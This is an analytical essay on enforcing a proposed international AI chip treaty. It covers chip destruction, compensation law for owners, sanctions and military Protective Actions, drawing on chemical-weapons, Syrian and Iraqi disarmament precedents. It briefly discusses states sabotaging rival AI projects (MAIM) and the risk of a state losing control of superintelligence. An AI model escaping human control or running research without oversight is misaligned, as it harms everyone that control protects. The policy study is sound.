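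The American programme also cost far more than planned. In 1985 the Army expected to spend $1.7 billion and finish by 1994. By 2001 the estimate had risen to $24 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disposal of Chemical Arms in U.S. Lags as Costs Mount*. The GAO (1997), which audits the US government for Congress, attributed the problems to public fear of incineration, environmental procedures, legal requirements and the introduction of other disposal methods. In *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023), the head of a Kentucky citizens' commission said the main challenge was convincing the military to neutralise the chemicals instead of burning them.

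Destroying chips should not take decades, because shredded circuit boards need only ordinary recycling precautions, not the much stricter ones that nerve agent requires. Lawsuits or a shortage of inspectors could still delay it. During a delay, the sealed chips at the example site could still be used to complete a forbidden run in only four to five days. If a delay looks likely, crews should crack the processors first and leave the shredding for later.

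The Convention also let states convert the factories that had made chemical weapons to peaceful purposes, as long as a converted factory would be no easier to turn back to making weapons than an ordinary chemical plant. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts 97 declared factories in 14 countries, of which states destroyed 74 and converted 23. The OPCW still monitors seven of the converted factories.

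Something similar might be possible for chips, since slow links between them hamper training much more than everyday use. Nvidia limited the links on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, but the limit was much too mild to prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times their proposed ceiling. A treaty would need far slower links, and a way to make the change permanent on chips that had already left the factory.

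### Syria's chemicals at sea

Most of this destruction was a duty the parties had accepted together. Iraq's forced disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War was closer to a penalty, and so was Syria's chemical disarmament. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

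Destroying the most dangerous chemicals during Syria's civil war was too risky, and no country agreed to do it on its own soil. Danish and Norwegian ships collected the stockpile from the port of Latakia between January and June 2014. Crews at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro then moved about 600 tonnes to an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, and the OPCW reported the transfer complete on 2 July. Machines on board broke the chemicals down with water and other reagents, finishing in August. Commercial plants, including one at Ellesmere Port in England, destroyed most of the rest. The OPCW announced on 7 August that almost three-quarters of the stockpile was gone.

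Syria did not declare everything it had. Rozei reports that OPCW investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons multiple times between 2013 and 2018, including a sarin attack in 2017, three years after the country had supposedly given up the means to make sarin. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been linked to the chemical programme.

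The crew of the *Cape Ray* could account for every tonne of Syrian chemicals they destroyed, but that did not tell them what Syria had kept. Similarly, destruction certificates for 10,000 chips would not show how many the state still had, so inspectors would also need sales records to show how many it had acquired.

Transporting chips poses almost the opposite problem from transporting Syria's chemicals, which hardly anyone wanted. Plenty of governments and dealers would like 10,000 working H100s. If the treaty body has already decided to destroy the chips, it should have the processors cracked before they leave the building. The lorries would then carry scrap, and nobody would have to trust the country that received it.

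### Why chips are a harder case

| | INF Treaty | START I bombers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria | Example site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Mutual duty | Mutual duty | Duty on all parties | Duty accepted under threat | Penalty |
| Amount | 2,692 missiles | 365 American B-52s | 72,304 tonnes | About 1,300 tonnes, included in the Convention's total | 10,000 chips, about 10 tonnes |
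| Main method | Burning, explosion, cutting | Cutting into pieces | Incineration or neutralisation | Neutralisation at sea, commercial plants | Cracking, then shredding |
| Main evidence | Rival's inspectors | Satellites, some inspections | OPCW inspectors | OPCW inspectors | Inspectors beside the shredder |
| Time | 3 years | Up to 60 days per aircraft | 26 years | Most within a year | About 2 weeks |

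Chips are physically easier to destroy than any of these weapons. They don't explode or leak, and ordinary recycling machines can destroy them in about two weeks. The difficulties come from their small size and large number, and from what the violator gets in return.

Missiles and bombers are large enough for inspectors to count one by one, and losing track of one would be a serious incident. An inspector could overlook a box of eight H100s. One missing box would matter little, because its chips would need about four years to reach the ceiling, but if one box in ten went missing, the violator would have 1,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have to record, within days, thousands of small objects almost as carefully as earlier inspectors recorded missiles.

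American and Soviet crews also destroyed their missiles knowing that the other side was doing the same. Soviet officers watched in Texas while Americans watched at sites such as Saryozek in Kazakhstan, so each government had a reason to treat its visitors fairly. A violator that gives up its chips gets no such reciprocity. The other parties could offer to lift sanctions in return, but they should hold back most of the relief until the last batch is destroyed, because destroying the earlier batches adds little breakout time.

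The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also banned new production, so no party could lawfully replace what it had destroyed. The MIRI draft lets chip factories keep running, so destruction achieves little unless the treaty body also stops the violator from buying more chips.

Destroying chips also wastes useful hardware, since H100s in custody can still earn money from permitted work, whereas a retired B-52 earned nothing. For the example site, custody abroad is therefore the better first choice if a reliable host will take the chips. Destruction makes more sense if no such host exists or if the state is about to leave the treaty. Either penalty could fall on companies that had no part in the violation, because most AI chips belong to companies. This problem hardly arose with the missiles, bombers and chemical stockpiles, which belonged to governments.

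## What owners lose and who pays them

A treaty binds states, but an order to hand over chips mostly takes property from companies. Suppose the operator of the example site bought 6,000 of its 10,000 chips with a bank loan and leases the other 4,000 from a foreign firm. Dozens of customers rent computing time there and keep files on the servers. The operator ran a forbidden training job that nobody else knew about. Taking all 10,000 chips would punish the operator, but it would also harm the leasing firm, the bank and the customers.

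The MIRI draft has no rule on paying any of these owners. Scher and colleagues discuss payment only for the routine consolidation of chips. They suggest that the United States might do this through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. The clauses on relinquishment, Protective Actions and withdrawal don't mention owners. National courts would therefore decide most claims, using law developed for smuggling, sanctions and wartime requisition.

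### Forfeiture and takings in the United States

A company that uses its property to commit a crime can lose that property without compensation. This is called forfeiture, and it would cover the operator's 6,000 chips if Congress made breaking the treaty's rules a crime.

The Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits how much the government can seize as a penalty. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash that he had not declared. The money was lawful, and the maximum fine under the sentencing rules was $5,000. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate. A company that merely failed to declare its chips could make the same argument, so Congress would need to explain in the statute why an undeclared cluster is more dangerous than undeclared cash. Full forfeiture would be much easier to justify for a forbidden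 training run.

The Constitution gives innocent owners limited protection against forfeiture. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico keep a leased yacht because the people renting it had marijuana on board, although the leasing company knew nothing about it. Congress added protection in 2000, so under most federal civil forfeiture laws owners now keep their property if they did not know about the crime, or if they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. The 2000 law counts leaseholders and lenders with a recorded security interest as owners, but it does not cover customs forfeitures.

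The foreign leasing firm could probably use this defence. Its case would be weaker if it had ignored warning signs, such as a customer who wanted 4,000 chips delivered to an unmarked building. A law implementing a chip treaty could define what a lessor must check, so that honest firms would know in advance whether the defence would protect them.

If the government takes a company's declared chips because somebody else in the country broke the treaty, forfeiture does not apply. The company would instead rely on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The clause protects movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it to a programme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. The clause also protects nationals of friendly countries,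 and a treaty cannot override it.

One of the government's two main counterarguments would be that it may restrict dangerous property without paying. In 2018 it ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021 because a ban on machine guns already limited what the owners could lawfully possess. The Supreme Court later struck down the order for a different reason. On the appeals court's reasoning, people who bought chips after Congress passed a law implementing the treaty would have bought them subject to the risk of having to surrender them. Owners who bought theirs earlier would have a stronger claim to compensation.

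The other argument is military necessity. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid for the fuel it used, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it owed nothing for the terminals. A government that destroyed chips hours before a forbidden run finished could cite this case. The argument would be much weaker against a company whose chips had sat sealed in a warehouse for a year.

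Temporary custody can also be a taking. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the owner a fair rent and that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers. A cloud company could make a similar claim if its customers moved to a competitor while its chips were in custody.

### Freezing foreign-owned chips

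If the chips are in the United States and a foreigner has an interest in them, the president can act faster under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block the chips, so that nobody may use, move or sell them without a licence.

Blocking leaves the owner with title. The president may confiscate the property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only if the owner took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion from the Iraqi state. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law to allow the confiscation of Russian state assets. Because a secret training run is not an armed attack, confiscating chips under a treaty would also require a separate law.

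Owners of blocked property rarely get compensation, even if the property becomes worthless. George Paradissiotis, a Cypriot businessman, held stock options that expired while American sanctions on Libya prevented him from exercising them. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that this was not a taking that required compensation. Foreign owners whose H100s lost half their value during a freeze would be in much the same position, so the government would probably owe them nothing.

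### What Congress did for chemical inspections

The United States has already had to fit an intrusive arms treaty into its property law. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors enter private chemical plants, and in 1998 Congress passed an Implementation Act that covers searches and liability.

If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, American rules require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The same distinction would work for chips, but getting a warrant takes time. At the example site, each day of delay would allow nearly another full training run at the treaty's ceiling.

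The Implementation Act also makes the US government liable when international inspectors take property or cause damage. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, for instance, an American appeals court dismissed the victims' claims on that ground. Under the Act, a chemical company can sue the government instead, although it must give a year's notice before claiming compensation for a taking. The government is then supposed to recover the money from whoever was responsible. People convicted of chemical weapons offences must also repay the cost of seizing, storing and destroying their materials.

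A chip law could copy most of this, but it would still have to specify who pays when the treaty body orders the removal of an innocent company's chips and the inspectors have done nothing wrong.

### Two European cases

The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, including property owned by companies. Two judgments by its court in Strasbourg concern governments that took or held property because of UN sanctions.

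Bosphorus, a Turkish charter airline, leased two aircraft for four years from Yugoslavia's national carrier. It sent one to Dublin for maintenance in 1993, and Ireland impounded the plane under a European regulation that carried out UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. Nobody accused Bosphorus of evading the sanctions, but it lost most of its lease and received no compensation (*Bosphorus v. Ireland*, 2005).

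The Strasbourg court unanimously found no violation. European Community law required Ireland to carry out the impounding, and the Community protected fundamental rights about as well as the Convention did. The court therefore presumed that Ireland had acted lawfully unless the protection in this case was manifestly deficient. It also treated the impounding as a control on the use of property, which is easier to justify without payment than taking ownership.

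Unlike the business in that case, the foreign leasing firm at the example site is the owner, not the user. The case would still worry it, because it shows that an innocent business can lose years of income when a government follows an international rule. However, the presumption that helped Ireland depended on the Community's courts. The MIRI draft gives companies no court or appeals panel, so a European government could not count on the same presumption when carrying out a relinquishment order.

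*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned confiscation. After the invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council told states to freeze the assets of senior figures in Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq's reconstruction. A UN committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it believed to have handled money for the Iraqi secret services, and a Panamanian company he managed. Switzerland ordered their Swiss assets confiscated in 2006. The Swiss supreme court checked that their names were on the list but held that it could not examine whether they belonged on it.

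The Strasbourg court found, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair trial. It reasoned that the resolution did not clearly forbid judicial review, so Swiss judges should at least have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary. The court did not decide whether the confiscation itself was justified.

A company facing a chip order would need a similar hearing, and the evidence against it might come from satellites or informants that a government wants to keep secret. Judges with security clearance could see the evidence, and the company could get a summary. The hearing can come after the chips are switched off, as long as it's before anyone destroys them.

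### Foreign investors and Chinese law

A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty, which lets companies take a government to international arbitration. These treaties normally allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation.

Governments often reply that they were using their police powers, their ordinary authority to protect the public. In 2005 arbitrators rejected a claim by Methanex, a Canadian company, over California's ban on a petrol additive. They held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted through a fair process, is usually not an expropriation. A general ban on unmonitored clusters would fit this description, but an order taking one company's declared chips because its host government broke the treaty would fit poorly, since the company did nothing dangerous.

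Many investment treaties also have an exception for essential security interests, but arbitrators disagree about how far it goes. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that let the company Devas use satellite spectrum, partly because India's armed forces needed the spectrum. One tribunal accepted the security defence for 60% of the spectrum and found that India had expropriated the rest. Another tribunal, hearing a claim by Deutsche Telekom over the same cancellation, rejected the defence entirely. Parties to a chip treaty could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing that its penalties count as security measures under their investment treaties and by setting up their own claims panel.

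The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty, so an American company with chips in Shanghai would depend mainly on Chinese law. China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation. Under the Civil Code, authorities that requisition property in an emergency must return it afterwards and pay for any damage or loss. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 promises foreign investors timely, fair and reasonable compensation. Neither China nor the United States compensates owners for property confiscated for an offence.

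The two countries' written rules are therefore closer than one might expect, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot strike down national laws. A foreign company would have little chance of winning a case that the leadership wanted it to lose.

### Lenders, cloud customers and the state

Banks and private funds now lend large sums against AI chips. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt facility for Elon Musk's xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it out until they recover the loan. Some loans are much smaller. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) links to a report of a $14 million loan secured by a single rack in Shanghai.

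A government that takes the chips also takes the lender's collateral. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the US government took unfinished navy boats when their builder defaulted, which made the suppliers' liens on the boats worthless. The Supreme Court required the government to compensate the suppliers. But lenders would find their losses hard to prove. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* notes that most rental deals are private and that there is no good reference for the chips' residual value. McNulty adds that a cluster's value depends on its condition and on the staff who know how to run it. Packing up 1,250 servers would therefore destroy some of that value even if every chip survived.

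Companies that lease out chips could insure against losing them, as aircraft lessors do. More than 400 leased aircraft stayed in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ordered insurers to pay the leasing companies under their war-risk policies. Insurers would probably refuse to cover chips in countries they suspected of breaking the treaty.

Cloud customers don't own the chips, so they would probably get refunds for computing time they had paid for. Losing access to their files would be a bigger problem. When US authorities shut down the file-sharing service Megaupload in January 2012, its data was on more than 1,100 rented servers in Virginia. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, had lawfully stored his videos there. He asked a court to return them that spring, but years later he still didn't have them.

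The example site would have slightly more servers. Each could hold about 30 terabytes, or

1,250 × 30 terabytes ≈ 38 petabytes

in total. Copying everything at 100 gigabits per second would take about five weeks. Inspectors could not simply return the drives, because a customer's folder might contain a copy of the forbidden model. They could let customers identify their files, check those for model weights, and release the rest in order of urgency, with hospitals and payment systems first.

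The violating state has the weakest claim to payment, and it has none for its own chips if it agreed to the penalty when it joined the treaty. Its property abroad is harder to seize, because courts generally may not take a foreign state's military property to satisfy a debt. In 2012, Ghana detained an Argentine naval ship at the request of NML Capital, a hedge fund's subsidiary that held unpaid Argentine bonds. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release within weeks. Property that a state uses for business, such as a state-owned cloud company's data centre, has much less protection.

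Chips that a military holds in its own country are more a political problem than a legal one. The MIRI draft provides for less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites but does not exempt them from relinquishment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. A violator would presumably give up civilian chips first, so a penalty that specified only the number of chips would fall mostly on companies.

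### What 10,000 chips are worth

The whole site would have cost about $310 million new at the MIRI draft's 2025 price of $31,250 a chip. But courts normally award what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking, and several figures for that are plausible.

| Basis | Per chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| New, at the draft's 2025 price | $31,250 | $313 million |
| That price after two years, with a five-year accounting life | $18,750 | $188 million |
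| That price after two years, with a six-year accounting life | $20,833 | $208 million |
| Used chips, third quarter of 2026 | $22,000–27,000 | $220–270 million |
| Refurbished eight-chip servers, 2026 | $30,750 | $308 million |
| New eight-chip servers, 2026 | $40,555 | $406 million |

The used-chip range comes from IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) and is based on a marketplace's estimates rather than completed sales. IntuitionLabs also collected the accounting lives, which large cloud companies set at five to six years for most of their servers. The server prices are median asking prices from Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*. They are for complete machines, including processors, memory and cases that the used-chip figure leaves out.

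The middle of the used-chip range gives a value of $245 million. That already reflects the chips' age, so a court should not subtract two years of depreciation from it. It is higher than either accounting value because H100s have kept their price unusually well. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian news report using figures from the firm Silicon Data, says H100s had lost less than half of their launch price after four years. The newer B200 was selling for 58% more than at its launch.

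SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most observers in late 2025 expected H100 rents to keep falling steeply, but demand then outran supply. The shortage may not last. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation of chips lowers what buyers will pay for old ones, and that a glut could make prices collapse. An owner whose chips were taken during a shortage could be paid far more than one who lost the same chips a year later.

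Compensation also depends on where the chips are valued. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices five to six times the American level. With a similar markup on H100s, the example site would be worth well over $1 billion locally. Compensation at that price would reward smugglers for the markup the embargo created. In a comparable case in 1950, the US Supreme Court held that the wartime ceiling price was enough compensation for a trader whose pepper the Army had requisitioned. A treaty could likewise base compensation on the lawful price in an open market.

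Lost use comes on top if the chips sit idle before the final decision. EconoTimes put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. If customers rent 80% of the available hours, the site earns

10,000 × 8,760 hours × 80% × $2.95 ≈ $207 million

a year. Subtracting about $29 million for the building and electricity leaves $178 million, or $89 million for six months in custody. The choice of index makes a noticeable difference. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Those two rates would produce awards of $82 million and $109 million for the six months.

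Suppose that the treaty body keeps the chips after those six months, by which time their price has fallen by 8%. An innocent owner of the whole site would be due

$225 million + $89 million = $314 million,

which happens to be almost exactly what the chips cost new. If the chips go back to the owner instead, only the $89 million is due. The owner should not also receive the fall in their price, since the rent already pays for using up part of their life.

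At these rents, a year and a half of lost use is worth more than the chips' resale value. A treaty body that expects a longer dispute would save money by buying innocent owners' chips at the start.

### Whether innocent owners should be paid

One view is that owners should not be compensated for chips lost to a penalty. On this view, they chose to put their chips in the country that broke the treaty, and they could have asked more questions or bought insurance. The threat of an uncompensated loss gives them a reason to watch their customers and press the government to comply. Compensation would weaken that incentive, and its cost might make other parties reluctant to enforce the treaty.

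This argument is convincing for the operator that ran the forbidden job. It is much less convincing for owners who could not have known, mainly because they would be more likely to hide their chips if they expected no payment. Suppose a company has 40 H100s worth about $1 million and expects inspectors to find one in four hidden clusters. If it hides the chips, it has a three-in-four chance of keeping them, which is worth $750,000 on average. If it expects to lose declared chips without payment, the fine for hiding them would have to exceed $3 million to make declaring the better choice. If it expects to be paid $800,000 for them, declaring is better even with no fine. Few companies would be certain of losing declared chips, so these figures exaggerate the temptation to hide them, but the temptation would still be greater without payment.

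Experience with guns is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Australia bought about 650,000 newly banned firearms in 1996 and 1997, using money from a temporary tax. It also threatened to prosecute anyone who kept one, so payment was not the only reason people handed them in. American owners handed in few bump stocks when the government offered no payment, although many may have destroyed theirs at home.

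Scher and colleagues would similarly use payment to bring chips into monitored buildings. Governments could buy the chips outright, or owners could keep them and receive incentives such as cheap electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repaired them for a secret cluster. They rate these programmes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 10,000 or more, where other methods work better. Governments would need to set the price carefully, because an offer above the market rate would encourage people to import chips just to sell them to the government.

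These programmes apply before a violation. After a violation, the violating state should pay the innocent owners on its territory, since it is responsible for the breach. If the owners are domestic, this mostly moves money within the country, but payments to foreign owners make the penalty heavier. The state can then try to recover the money from the guilty company.

A state that defies the treaty may refuse to pay. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council solved this by taking a share of Iraq's oil revenue. The UN Compensation Commission used that money to pay $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, but it did not finish until 2022. The enforcers of a chip treaty can raise money faster by selling the chips to an owner in good standing or renting them out, provided they don't destroy them.

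At the example site, the foreign firm's 4,000 chips and six months of lost rent total about $126 million (40% of $314 million). If the treaty body returned those chips to a monitored building in the firm's own country, it would owe only the lost rent, about $36 million. The operator's 6,000 chips are worth $135 million after six months. If the operator still owes the bank $100 million and the bank is innocent, the bank receives $100 million of that value, and forfeiture costs the operator only $35 million. A company that has borrowed heavily therefore has little of its own money at risk, so the law should add a fine or prison sentences for its managers.

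| Claimant | What it should receive | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company that broke the rules | Nothing | – |
| Innocent owner in the violating state | Market value, or rent during custody | Violating state |
| Foreign owner | Its chips back where possible, plus lost rent | Violating state, or sale of forfeited chips |
| Innocent lender | The unpaid loan, up to the chips' value | Sale of forfeited chips, or the owner's award |
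| Cloud customer | Lawful files and a refund | Operator, or violating state |
| Violating state | Nothing, unless it negotiates a reward | – |

Ukraine is a precedent for negotiated rewards to states. It had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had not violated a treaty, and it argued that the uranium in the warheads was valuable property. Under a January 1994 agreement with the United States and Russia, it sent the warheads to Russia for dismantling and received fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. The first exchange, within ten months, was at least 200 warheads for fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the deliveries. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

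The fuel gave Ukraine the peaceful benefit of the material without the weapons. The equivalent for chips is computing time in a monitored facility abroad. At $2.95 per chip-hour, $245 million would buy 83 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 H100s for more than 11 months. Hospitals and businesses could keep their services running, and the state would have no hardware to misuse.

Ukraine received the reactor fuel it was promised for giving up its nuclear weapons, but the security assurances in the same deal did not stop Russia from invading in 2014 and 2022. A state giving up chips could trust compensation that arrived with each shipment more than a promise that others had to keep for decades, so the computing time it receives in return should start when the first chips leave.

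## When the violator refuses

Some states would refuse any payment for their chips. A government that expects its hidden site to give it a decisive lead may keep the chips running and accept the consequences. The other parties can then cut off its supplies and trade, which leaves the 10,000 chips where they are, or they can use force.

### Pressure short of force

An embargo on new chips, spare parts and repairs would take years to have much effect. If 5% of its H100s failed each year and nobody could mend or replace them, the site would still have

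10,000 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7,700 chips

after five years, enough to reach the treaty's training ceiling in a day and a half. Withholding operating licences would work faster, but only on declared chips that have a lock.

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 episodes of economic sanctions since the First World War and judged about a third at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five. In many of the others, he found that force had decided the outcome. A government that thinks advanced AI will let it dominate its rivals is particularly hard to sway with sanctions, because it wants the chips more than trade.

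The parties can also intercept shipments. A state may search cargo in its own ports, as Italy did with Libya's centrifuge parts, but on the high seas a warship normally needs permission from the country where the other ship is registered. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded the *So San* and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because it had no legal ground to keep the cargo. Members of a chip treaty could consent in advance to searches of their ships and aircraft. A full naval blockade could count as aggression under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, which includes blockades.

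### Protective Actions under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft leaves the decision to use force to individual states. Any party may take Protective Actions against another party or a state outside the treaty without asking the Executive Council first. The acting state must have "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence, but the draft does not define that term or require the state to show its evidence to anyone beforehand.

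The acting state must publish a Protective Action Statement when it begins the action, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets it targets, and promise to stop once the target meets stated conditions. For the example site, it might name one building and promise to end the operation when inspectors have sealed the servers. A government that made this promise publicly would find it harder to move on to other targets.

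The draft also requires states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical", and it bars them from using the operation to take territory or resources or to change a government. It forbids only permanent occupation, so soldiers could hold a data centre while technicians empty it. Operations must end once the threat is gone or the violator has verifiably given up its chip clusters.

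The Executive Council can later penalise an unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted action like any other violation, unless a Council member blocks the finding. An earlier version, *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, would also require the Council to report to the Conference of the Parties, so every treaty member would at least learn the result.

In the most unusual clause, parties promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation or aggression, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. A state that joins therefore accepts that others may bomb its data centres. But the promise binds only parties to the treaty, and it covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, so a violator could dispute the evidence and claim a right to retaliate.

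Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. They spell it out because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty, and because a written clause can include safeguards against misuse.

The legal basis for using force is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments reject any right to strike first. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

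A treaty can't override the UN Charter, but its members might consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, although it has never used this power. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is still valid if the government objects at the time of the intervention. Security Council authorisation would avoid this dispute.

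### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project before it was finished, because a state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

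The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state practising MAIM disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The threat of disruption can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. States would begin with mild interference and become more aggressive if the rival carried on. The clearest reason to act would be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement.

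Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such a standoff may arise by default. They add that the threat alone could lead governments to restrain their own developers.

Article XII relies on the same fear of sabotage as MAIM but sets the limits much earlier. Inspectors can count undeclared chips and measure unauthorised training, whereas under MAIM a foreign government would need very good spies to tell how far a laboratory had automated its research. The treaty also gives a violator a definite way to end the coercion. MAIM's advantage is that it does not require states to sign an agreement.

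MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends moving the limits in this direction, to chip factories or large concentrations of chips. It also suggests that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them.

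Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and one that keeps going despite repeated sabotage reveals its intentions. They also argue that governments will accept inspections only under this sort of pressure, so deterrence may lead to a treaty.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together,

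0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one analyst's guesses. A treaty could plausibly raise the last two, because a state has a better excuse for enforcing a limit its rival signed, and the rival loses less by backing down if it can keep its existing AI services.

### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

The closest precedent for disarmament as a penalty followed a military defeat. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, and on 3 April the UN Security Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 km, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare what it held, and it could not freely sell oil until the Council was satisfied that it had complied. Iraq accepted these terms on 6 April.

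The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the destruction of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. Inspectors could visit undeclared sites without notice and use their own aircraft, which was far more access than any state had accepted voluntarily.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991, guards fired into the air as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment out of a military base. In September, soldiers held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not return documents about the nuclear weapons programme. That summer, Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons to conceal how many it had made. Inspectors later dug up fragments but could never fully confirm the numbers.

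UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients. The IAEA had the last known weapons-usable nuclear material flown out of Iraq in early 1994.

Iraq hid its biological programme for longer, denying until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. That August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. In 1996, crews under UNSCOM's supervision demolished Al-Hakam, a supposed animal-feed plant that had produced anthrax.

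Iraq had less and less reason to cooperate. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying, and in 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

At the end of October 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. It relented in November under threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM soon reported more obstruction. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over the next four days. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions. The strikes damaged missile factories and other military sites, but inspectors did not return for almost four years.

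In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had forbidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, a search team of more than 1,000 people, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Over the following years, American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were corroded and dated from before 1991. The inspections and sanctions had largely worked, although outsiders couldn't tell at the time.

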